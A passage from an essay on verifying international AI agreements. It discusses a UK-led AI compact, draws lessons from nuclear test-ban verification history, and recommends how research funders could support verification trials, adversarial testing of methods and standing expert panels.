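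- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The third aim comes closest to verification, but it concerns checks on companies. The announcement does not cover how one government would check another, or what would happen to a country that broke its commitments. The government's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants an international agreement before he introduces an AI law in Britain.

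The obstacles journalists describe are mostly political. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, mentions American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could start without every important country, which Annex 2 of the test ban treaty does not allow. But if the United States and China stayed out, it would not cover the countries whose AI projects worry others most.

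The Compact could still be useful for verification. If companies voluntarily let independent experts examine their models and data centres, researchers could test methods that a stricter agreement might need later. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which might give some of them their first practical experience of such checks.

### What research funders could do differently

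Funders could pay for work on how much verification is enough, as well as on the instruments. Researchers could ask sceptical legislators, military officers and intelligence analysts how large a hidden training run would have to be to worry them, and what evidence would satisfy them. They should get the answers in writing before anyone knows what the instruments can do, a step the Eisenhower administration skipped before the 1958 conference of experts. A specific figure would give engineers a target, but better instruments will probably not win over a sceptic who refuses to name one.

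It also matters who tests the methods. Baker and colleagues want teams of experts to try to defeat each proposal, and Harack and colleagues suggest paying people who find flaws. Funders could recruit some of these testers from people who doubt that AI agreements are wise, and let them publish what they find. A method that known sceptics have tried and failed to defeat is more likely to persuade other sceptics, just as Schlesinger carried more weight with Republicans in 1999 than the Nobel laureates did.

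Practical trials are another priority. Funders could pay AI companies to host inspections of ordinary training runs, with researchers from rival countries taking part where security rules allow. The first trials will probably go badly, but they can expose faults in a design, as the seismologists' 1991 trial did. Trials would also provide figures for false alarms and missed violations, which negotiators will want and nobody can calculate from theory alone.

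The results also have to reach politicians in time, and the results of the two National Academies reviews did not. A standing panel that worked mainly from public information could update its findings every year. Its members should include people trusted by the politicians most likely to object.

Some of the research money should go to problems that verification cannot solve. Senators asked how the United States would maintain its warheads without tests. Governments that limit AI will similarly ask what they are giving up in medicine, industry and defence, and whether they can get some of those benefits another way. They will also need a plan for handling unclear evidence, since an unexplained gap in a data centre's log could cause the same kind of dispute as the tremors near Lop Nur.

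Finally, funders could hire treaty lawyers alongside engineers. The lawyers could draft an agreement that lets the first countries to join start inspecting one another at once and adds others as they ratify. Inspectors would gain experience while other countries were still deciding, and senators or their foreign counterparts could judge the inspections by their results.
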